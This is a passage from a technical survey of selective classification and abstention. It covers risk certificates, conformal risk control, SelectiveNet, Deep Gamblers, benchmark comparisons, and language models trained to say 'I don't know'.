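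*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) is one of several recent papers that apply similar certificates to language models. Its method limits selective risk with high probability. It computes a binomial bound at each of K thresholds, dividing δ by K, and chooses the most permissive threshold whose bound meets the target. If none does, it reports that the target is unattainable. With 100 thresholds, certifying a 2% error rate at 99.9% confidence requires at least 570 answers, even if all are correct. However, the printed algorithm tries every calibration score as a threshold and does not divide δ, so the theorem does not cover it.

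*COIN* (2025) also gives a high-probability guarantee on selective risk for question answering. *I-CALM* (2026) provides the same kind of guarantee using a language model's stated confidence in its answer. The guarantee holds even if that confidence is inaccurate, because the certificate does not require an accurate score. Kotte's high-probability guarantee on selective risk also covers partial errors, such as finding only some of the names in a document. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies SGR itself to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

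### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal methods use labelled calibration examples to make guarantees about new ones, assuming only that the order of the examples carries no information. One of them, conformal risk control, limits the expected loss, averaged over both the calibration sample and the new input. This is weaker than a high-probability guarantee. If nine calibration samples in ten lead to an error rate of 2% and the tenth leads to 32%, the average is 5%, which meets a 5% limit.

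The basic method suits the joint error rate, which can only fall when the threshold rises. It picks the lowest threshold at which

(wrong answers in the calibration sample + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the size of the whole calibration sample. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a target of 5%, it allows 49 wrong answers. The joint error rate on new inputs is then at most 5% on average, but if the system answers only half of them, selective risk could be 10%.

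*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) used this approach to limit the joint error rate, which is the share of all questions to which a language model gives a hallucinated answer. One version of the bound holds on average, and another holds with high probability.

Selective risk is harder to control this way, because it rises when a stricter threshold removes right answers. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, rewrites the target as a limit on a total that goes up by 1 − α for each wrong answer and down by α for each right one. The resulting guarantee on selective risk holds on average, up to a slack that depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when one calibration example is removed. In an ImageNet experiment with 1,000 calibration images and a target risk of 10%, the estimated slack was 0.006. The uncorrected rule's risk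 was very slightly above the target, and the corrected rule's was slightly below it. Learn then Test was much more cautious, as expected given its stronger guarantee.

In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out that this slack has to be divided by coverage. A slack of 0.006 adds 1 percentage point to the limit on selective risk at 60% coverage, but 3 points at 20%. They also construct a case in which an earlier rule for language models exceeds its target. That rule takes the most permissive threshold that keeps the budget balanced on the calibration sample.

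Their own method removes the slack by starting from a safe threshold, whose risk is known to be below the target by some margin, and searching only a limited distance past it. Suppose the network answers half the inputs at the safe threshold with a selective risk of 3%, the target is 5%, and there are 1,000 calibration inputs. Under the simpler of their two certificates, the search can go at most seven calibration inputs past the safe threshold, which adds at most 0.7 percentage points of coverage. The guarantee is on selective risk and holds on average. When the designer has to verify the margin on separate data, that average guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

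Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, guarantee both the joint and the selective error rate, each on average. They recommend the joint version when total harm must stay under a fixed limit, and the selective version when harm must stay in proportion to the number of answers. Their selective version takes the share of errors among the answers in each batch of new inputs, counts a batch with no answers as zero, and averages over batches. It also covers losses that are not simply right or wrong, such as the money wasted on developing an ineffective drug.

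Some work on language models still assigns a value to abstaining without certifying an error rate. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, give a model a reward of 1 for a right final answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount in between for abstaining. The model stops partway through its reasoning when its estimated chance of success falls below the abstention reward. On a set of olympiad problems, this raised the accuracy of the small model Phi-3 from 16% with no abstention to 64% on the tenth of problems it still answered. A user who needed a guaranteed error rate would have to certify the threshold separately.

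### When new inputs differ from the calibration sample

All the certificates above can fail when the distribution changes. In the five-group example, a change in the mix of X-rays raised selective risk from 5% to 6.25% at the same threshold. Brom found much larger effects. A threshold calibrated on English voice-assistant commands to guarantee 95% accuracy achieved it in only 8 of 51 other language settings. A guarantee calibrated on clean text also failed when the text contained ordinary typing errors.

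Kotte moved certified thresholds from one data set to another in 16 cases where the model's error rate on the new data was above the target. Selective risk exceeded the target in 14 of them. Adjusting the threshold after each answer did not help at any of the seven step sizes tested. A monitor that saw the true label of every new input did better because it certified none of the 16.

Other methods replace the assumption of an unchanged distribution with a weaker one. Bai and Jin extend their guarantees to cases where the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. That would cover the five-group example, but not a hospital that changes how it diagnoses pneumonia. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) allows an adversary to choose the inputs and gives the learner only partial feedback on its responses. It aims to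 control selective risk over a long run of inputs. The total excess over the target should grow more slowly than the number of rounds, but the risk can still exceed the target in parts of the run.

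## SelectiveNet: training the classifier and the rejector together for a target coverage

Adding a certified threshold doesn't change the trained network, which learned to label every image, including the ones it will later reject. Geifman and El-Yaniv argue that a network meant to answer only 70% of its inputs should train for that 70%. They compare this to two students preparing for an exam that has one question on each of ten topics and requires answers to only five. If both study for the same number of hours, the student who studies only the five easiest topics should get a better grade than the one who studies all ten.

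SelectiveNet applies this idea to the target-coverage problem. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes it as the first work that deliberately changed a network's architecture for selective classification. Its predictor and rejector are separate functions, as in boosting with abstention, but they share most of their layers.

### One body and three heads

An image first passes through a shared body, which can be any standard network. Geifman and El-Yaniv used a version of VGG-16 whose last shared layer describes each image with 512 numbers. Three small groups of layers, called heads, take these numbers as input:

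- The prediction head gives a softmax output for each class, and the class with the largest output is the proposed label.
- The selection head gives a single number between 0 and 1, written g(x). The network answers if g(x) is at least 0.5.
- The auxiliary head also predicts the label. It plays a part only in training.

A yes-or-no decision would give the training procedure no slope to follow, so during training g(x) acts as a weight. Let ℓ be the prediction head's loss on an example. For classification this is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the softmax output for the true class. Coverage φ is then the average of g(x) over the training examples, and the selective loss is

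(average of ℓ·g) / φ.

On its own, this loss would reward a network for giving almost all of the weight to a few easy images. A penalty for missing the target coverage c prevents that:

selective loss + λ·max(0, c − φ)².

Geifman and El-Yaniv set λ to 32, which they found large enough to maintain the coverage constraint throughout training. The full training loss is half of this sum plus half of the auxiliary head's loss, which is an ordinary average over all the examples.

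### Why the auxiliary head is there

In the selective loss, an image's influence on the shared body is proportional to g(x)/φ. At 70% coverage, an image with g(x) = 1 counts 1.43 times as much as it would in an ordinary average, and one with g(x) = 0.01 counts about 0.014 times as much. At the start of training, the body has not yet learned any useful features, so the selection head's choices are close to arbitrary. An image given a low weight then has little influence on what the body learns, so it stays hard to classify and its weight stays low. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that the network would overfit to the wrong subset of the images. The auxiliary head prevents this by giving every image the same weight throughout training.

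The explanation is plausible, but the paper reports no results for a network trained without the auxiliary head. It says that selective risk is poor when α, the weight of the selective loss in the full loss, is very small. But in the printed formula, a very small α leaves almost only the auxiliary loss, so this remark does not support the explanation. The auxiliary head also weakens the exam analogy, because half of the loss now trains the shared body on all ten topics.

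### The price inside the penalty

In SelectiveNet, the slope of the coverage penalty acts as a cost of abstaining, although the user never states one. If coverage is s below the target, the penalty is 32s², and raising coverage slightly lowers it at a rate of 64s. The implied cost is therefore 0.64 per unit of coverage at a shortfall of one percentage point (s = 0.01) and 3.2 at five points. It rises with the shortfall until it balances the extra loss from answering more inputs.

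In the five-group example, suppose that the target coverage is 80% and, for simplicity, that the loss counts errors instead of using cross-entropy. Just below 80% coverage, selective risk is about 10%, and the next inputs to answer have a conditional error of 25%. Answering more of them raises selective risk by (0.25 − 0.10)/0.8, or about 0.19, per unit of coverage. The penalty falls at the same rate when the shortfall s is 0.19/64, so coverage settles about 0.3 percentage points below the target.

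Multiplying this price by coverage and adding the selective risk gives 0.8 × 0.19 + 0.10, or about 0.25. That is the cost d at which Chow's rule would also stop within the fourth group. A larger λ would shrink the shortfall but barely change the implied cost, which depends on the target and the inputs. With cross-entropy, the price is in different units and can't be compared directly with d, since a single confident mistake can have a loss well above 1.

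### Missing the target, and calibrating

The penalty applies only to training images. The table shows coverage on the test images before any correction. It extends the earlier CIFAR-10 example, which had a target of 75%, to other targets. The middle column is for an ordinary network with a softmax threshold chosen on the training images.

| Target coverage | Softmax threshold | SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|
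| 70% | 60.2% | 77.3% |
| 80% | 68.0% | 82.6% |
| 85% | 72.1% | 85.3% |
| 90% | 76.4% | 87.7% |
| 95% | 82.3% | 91.0% |

Over all six targets, including 75%, test coverage missed the target by an average of 12.0 percentage points with the softmax threshold and 3.6 with SelectiveNet. The softmax threshold always accepted too few images. A network is usually more confident about images it trained on, so a threshold that accepts 80% of those accepts a smaller share of new ones. SelectiveNet accepted too many images at low targets and too few at high ones, so its test coverages spanned only 14 points while the targets spanned 25.

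Geifman and El-Yaniv correct this with coverage calibration, which replaces the fixed threshold of 0.5. The designer runs the trained network on n fresh inputs, which need no labels, and sorts them by g(x). For a target of 80%, the new threshold is the value that the top 80% of them reach. According to Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that true coverage is more than ε away from the target is at most

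2e^(−2nε²).

The paper omits the minus sign from the exponent, so the expression as printed always exceeds 2 and is useless as a bound on a probability. The formula that follows in the paper, ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), is correct. With δ = 0.05, coverage stays within 1.9 percentage points of the target for 5,000 inputs and within one point for about 18,400.

Strictly, Hoeffding's inequality applies to a threshold fixed in advance, but this threshold was chosen using the same n inputs. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gives the same bound for all thresholds at once, so the conclusion still holds as long as few inputs have exactly the same score.

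In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), Pugnana, Perini and colleagues applied this kind of calibration to 18 methods on 44 data sets. On two-class problems, the methods reached the full target in about 40% to 57% of the tests. This is expected, because a threshold aimed exactly at the target will fall slightly short about half the time. When a shortfall of two points was acceptable, the best method succeeded in 98% of the tests. A designer who treats the target as a strict minimum should therefore aim slightly above it.

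Calibration controls coverage but does not guarantee an error rate, because it uses no labels to check the network's answers. A designer who also needs a guaranteed error rate can run a method such as SGR on a labelled sample, with g(x) as the confidence score.

### Fewer mistakes than a softmax threshold

Geifman and El-Yaniv compared calibrated SelectiveNets with an ordinary network that had the same body and used its largest softmax output, called the softmax response, as its confidence score. The mistake counts below are for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and were calculated from the reported risks.

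| Coverage | Selective risk, SelectiveNet | Selective risk, softmax | Mistakes, SelectiveNet | Mistakes, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.16% | 4.55% | 395 | 432 |
| 90% | 2.43% | 2.89% | 219 | 260 |
| 85% | 1.43% | 1.78% | 122 | 151 |
| 80% | 0.86% | 1.05% | 69 | 84 |
| 75% | 0.48% | 0.63% | 36 | 47 |
| 70% | 0.32% | 0.42% | 22 | 29 |

SelectiveNet has the lower risk in every row. At 70% coverage it reduces risk by about a quarter, but that is a difference of only seven images. The dropout score again did about as well as softmax response, although it needed 100 passes through the network for each image.

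On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, SelectiveNet and softmax response had nearly equal risks at 95% coverage, 1.40% and 1.39%. At 80% coverage, SelectiveNet's risk was lower, at 0.53% compared with 0.61%. The largest difference was on photographs of cats and dogs, where SelectiveNet's risk at 80% coverage was 0.35% (14 mistakes in 4,000 answers), compared with 0.68% (27 mistakes) for softmax response.

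At full coverage, the tables list the same error for every method (6.79% on CIFAR-10), which is evidently the error of one ordinary network. They therefore do not show how accurately SelectiveNet's prediction head labels images when it cannot abstain. Without that figure, one cannot tell whether SelectiveNet makes fewer mistakes because it is better at choosing which images to reject or better at labeling images.

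SelectiveNet can also predict numbers. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this by predicting the strength of 1,030 concrete samples from their age and ingredients. A network that predicts numbers has no softmax outputs, so they compared SelectiveNet only with the dropout score. At 80% coverage, SelectiveNet's mean squared error was 30.48, against 35.53 for dropout. At 50%, the figures were 26.81 and 28.90. Below 90% coverage, SelectiveNet's error was 7% to 17% lower than dropout's. The paper's text mistakenly gives this range as 26.81% to 30.48%, which are SelectiveNet's squared errors at 50% and 80% coverage. SelectiveNet was also much faster, since it needed one pass per sample and the dropout score needed 200.

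### Does each coverage need its own network?

The exam analogy implies that a network trained for 70% coverage should be the best one at 70%. Training a separate network for every target takes a lot of compute, so it matters whether this is true. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained SelectiveNets on CIFAR-10 for five targets and calibrated each to all five coverages. The table gives the selective risks, averaged over three runs, with the ordinary network's results in the last row.

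| Trained for | At 70% | At 75% | At 80% | At 85% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.32% | 0.55% | 0.88% | 1.48% | 2.65% |
| 75% | 0.31% | 0.48% | 0.85% | 1.47% | 2.63% |
| 80% | 0.34% | 0.55% | 0.86% | 1.42% | 2.40% |
| 85% | 0.37% | 0.54% | 0.84% | 1.43% | 2.47% |
| 90% | 0.51% | 0.58% | 0.79% | 1.35% | 2.43% |
| Softmax response | 0.42% | 0.63% | 1.05% | 1.78% | 2.89% |

The network trained for a column's coverage beats all the others in only one of the five columns, the one for 75%. At 80% coverage, the network trained for 90% has a risk of 0.79%, compared with 0.86% for the one trained for 80%. Geifman and El-Yaniv conclude only that matched training is "nearly optimal", which is true, since most of the differences within a column are about as large as the variation between runs.

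A large mismatch does seem harmful. The network trained for 90% has a risk of 0.51% at 70% coverage, which is worse than softmax response, and the one trained for 70% is the weakest SelectiveNet at 90%. But the risk of the network trained for 80% is never more than 0.07 percentage points above that of the matched network, so a designer could train only that one and calibrate it to any coverage between 70% and 90%.

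SelectiveNet beats softmax response in 24 of the 25 combinations. Most of its advantage must therefore come from something the five training runs share, rather than from specialising in one level of coverage. The shared factor could be the selection head or the effect of the training loss on the rest of the network.

Geifman and El-Yaniv found a hint of the second effect in two-dimensional maps of the shared layer. Refused images formed fairly separate clusters by class in the ordinary network, while in SelectiveNet refused images of aeroplanes, ships and birds were mixed together. Geifman and El-Yaniv suggest that SelectiveNet uses no capacity to tell refused images apart, which leaves more for the images it classifies. If so, some of the benefit comes from the predictor.

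### Deep Gamblers: a payoff for betting

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, proposed an alternative in the same year that needs only one network for all coverages. They treat classification as a horse race with one horse per class. A gambler divides a stake among the m horses and may hold part of it back. The network accordingly has m + 1 softmax outputs, b₁ to bₘ for the bets and b₀ for the share held back. If the true class is j, the gambler ends up with

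o·bⱼ + b₀

times the original stake, where o is the payoff for the winning horse. The loss is minus the logarithm of this amount. After training, b₀ is the score for abstaining, and the designer sets a threshold on it using a validation set.

The payoff works much like a stated cost. If o is below 1, every bet loses money on average and the gambler should hold everything back. If o is above m, betting equally on all the horses makes a certain profit, so the gambler should hold nothing back. For payoffs between 1 and 2, the best gambler bets only on the most probable class, and only if its posterior probability p exceeds 1/o. The share held back is then

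b₀ = o(1 − p) / (o − 1).

With o = 1.5, b₀ is three times the conditional error. The gambler holds back 30% at p = 0.9, 60% at p = 0.8, and everything when p is two thirds or lower. Ranking inputs by b₀ therefore agrees with Chow's rule, except that it ties all inputs on which the gambler bets nothing.

When the payoff is above 2, ranking inputs by b₀, the share of the stake held back, can go wrong. Suppose there are ten classes and the payoff is 2.2, the best value that Liu and colleagues found for CIFAR-10. If an input has posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two classes, the best gambler splits the whole stake between them in those proportions, so b₀ is 0. If a second input has a probability of 0.9 for one class and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, the best gambler holds back 18%. A threshold on b₀ would therefore reject the second input before the first, although the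 first is four times as likely to be mislabelled.

The method worked well in tests, though a trained network need not match the ideal gambler. Liu and colleagues point out that one could calculate the ideal b₀ from the class probabilities without training a network for it. They think the loss helps mainly because the network learns a better internal representation, which would mean that the gain is in the classifier.

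Liu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 fit this view. At 80% coverage, their best single network had a selective risk of 0.66%, against SelectiveNet's published 0.86%. At 70%, its risk was higher, at 0.43% against 0.32%. But their network also had a lower error at full coverage, 6.12% against SelectiveNet's published 6.79%. At 90% coverage, its risk was 2.19% and SelectiveNet's was 2.43%, each 36% of that method's full-coverage error. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the difference at full coverage complicates the comparison.

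On CIFAR-10, the network sometimes learned to abstain on every image when the payoff was below 6.3. Liu and colleagues avoided this by training it as an ordinary classifier for the first 100 passes through the data. Like SelectiveNet's auxiliary head, this made the network learn from all the images.

### A better rejector or a better classifier?

SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers both change how the network learns and how it decides to abstain, so comparing them with an ordinary network does not separate the two effects. To separate them, one can train a network with SelectiveNet's loss, then ignore the selection head and rank inputs by the prediction head's largest softmax output. The classifier stays the same, so if the selection head is the source of the improvement, this change should increase the errors.

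Leo Feng and three co-authors reported the opposite in 2023. According to Pugnana and colleagues, Feng's group replaced the learned rejectors with softmax selection in SelectiveNet and in self-adaptive training, a method that adds an "abstain" class and gradually mixes the network's own predictions into the training labels. Softmax selection gave better results at every coverage and on every data set they tried, without extra computation. They concluded that the special training losses had produced better classifiers, but that the learned rejectors were limiting their performance. They also added a term based on the entropy of the class probabilities, to counter overfitting to easy examples, and reported further gains.

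A selection head might do worse because of how the selective loss trains it. The loss's slope with respect to one image's g(x) is proportional to the difference between that image's loss and the average loss among answered images. Once the network fits nearly all of its training images, every loss is close to zero and these differences reveal little about which new images will be hard. The two-stage boosting method had the same problem with memorised examples. The prediction head's softmax outputs, by contrast, already estimate the posterior probabilities, and Chow's rule needs only the largest of them.

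Better training of the selection head may narrow the difference. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) uses softmax response to guide SelectiveNet's selection head during training. The resulting head did much better on ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-100, than SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers did with softmax selection. The method also changes the classifier, so the ImageNet result does not prove that the new head ranks inputs better than the same network's softmax outputs would.

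Rabanser and Papernot measure the gap between a classifier and an ideal ranker, which helps separate the two effects. A more accurate classifier does not automatically have a smaller gap, because the ideal ranker has the same accuracy at full coverage. Rescaling the confidence scores does little to narrow the gap. In tests on CIFAR-100, self-adaptive training narrowed it slightly, and averaging the outputs of an ensemble of five separately trained networks narrowed it the most.

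Their main experiments leave out SelectiveNet, but they name learned "correctness heads" as one way to improve the ranking. Such a head uses the network's internal features to estimate whether the network's label is right. They also describe a test of whether this is worth doing, which checks if a second model can predict the classifier's mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does. The second model's advantage indicates how much ranking error a learned rejector could remove, and if it has no advantage, little ranking error remains.

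### Eighteen methods on 44 data sets

Most of the evidence so far comes from a few sets of small photographs, but Pugnana and colleagues used 20 image data sets and 24 tabular ones from areas such as finance and healthcare, with seven target coverages from 70% to 99%. Because the tasks differ in difficulty, they divided each method's selective risk by that of a classifier that always predicts the most common class.

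Plain softmax response and an ensemble that averages it over several networks had the lowest average errors. On two-class problems at 70% coverage, both had about 36% of the error of always predicting the most common class. Deep Gamblers was the worst there, at 56%. With more than two classes, the ensemble reached 12% and softmax response 13%. SelectiveNet was not among the two best or the two worst methods on either kind of problem.

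These averages do not establish a winner, because at each coverage between 8 and 14 methods were statistically indistinguishable from the best. The benchmark may also have put SelectiveNet at a small disadvantage, since Pugnana and colleagues tuned its settings at only three of the seven target coverages to save computing time. Even so, a method that requires a new network for each target should clearly outperform a simple threshold, and SelectiveNet did not. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) still calls the largest softmax output the "canonical" baseline for predicting a network's failures.

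SelectiveNet had the worst result on how well the rarer class was represented among the answered inputs. Pugnana and colleagues measured this on seven data sets where that class made up at most a quarter of the examples. At 70% coverage, the rarer class's share of the inputs SelectiveNet answered was only 37.5% of its share of all inputs. If 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a classifier with this ratio would answer for 700 patients, only about 53 of them ill. It would refuse 74% of the ill patients and 19% of the healthy ones.

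Most methods had this problem to some degree, and 11 of the 18 at least halved the rarer class's share. Two methods designed for unbalanced classes kept that share almost unchanged. They choose which inputs to refuse in a way that preserves the classifier's ability to rank members of the rare class above the others. A limit on overall coverage does not prevent such a skew, as the abalone experiment showed.

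### Language models trained to abstain

The same question has come up for language models. A developer can train a model to say "I don't know" or leave it unchanged and withhold answers whose confidence score is too low. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared the two approaches at the same coverage and separated the effect of better answers from that of better refusals.

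Let r₀ be the original model's error rate when it answers every question. At coverage φ, the selective risk is

r₀/φ − A − ((1 − φ)/φ)·D.

A is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, with the difference divided by the number of answered questions. D is the share of refused questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and coverage is 70%. If the model would have got 80% of the 300 refused questions wrong, D is 0.8 and 160 wrong answers remain, for a selective risk of 22.9%. If training also corrects a net 35 answers, A is 0.05 and the risk falls to 17.9%, although the refusals are no better than before.

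Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, for nine combinations in all. For the untrained models, D averaged 59.5% with a weak confidence score based on the probability of the generated words. It rose to 84.6% with semantic entropy, which measures how far several sampled answers differ in meaning. TruthRL averaged 84.3%, so the trained models were no better at choosing what to refuse than the untrained models with semantic entropy. Their advantage was in A, which averaged 5.1%.

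This suggested training a model only to answer correctly and adding a confidence threshold afterwards. The table gives the selective risk at TruthRL's coverage, averaged over the nine combinations. The "probe" is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to estimate whether its answer is right.

| Model | How it abstains | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Semantic entropy | 31.3% |
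| Original | Probe | 31.5% |
| TruthRL | Learned in training | 26.9% |
| Trained for accuracy only | Semantic entropy | 27.4% |
| Trained for accuracy only | Probe | 26.0% |

The accuracy-trained model with a probe had a selective risk 1.5 points lower on average than three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, and its risk was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. This average lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where it was 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points. These results suggest that training a model to abstain brought no general benefit over training it to answer and choosing a threshold afterwards.

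The threshold also lets the developer control coverage, whereas stating a cost through the rewards during training had little effect on how often the models abstained. By Chow's cost formula, TruthRL's three rewards for abstaining, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, correspond to costs d of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A model should answer more questions as the cost rises, but for one model on trivia questions, coverage was 72.7%, 72.7% and 73.9%. In eight of the nine combinations, the three coverages were within five points of each other.

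These results are evidence against training a model to answer and abstain at the same time, but not against learned rejectors in general. The probe is itself a learned rejector, trained on labelled answers after the predictor is finished, as in the two-stage method of Mao and colleagues. The order matters because training for accuracy often made a model's own confidence signals less informative. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores that need no labels, including semantic entropy, often became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe remained comparatively stable because Zhang and colleagues refitted it to the trained model.
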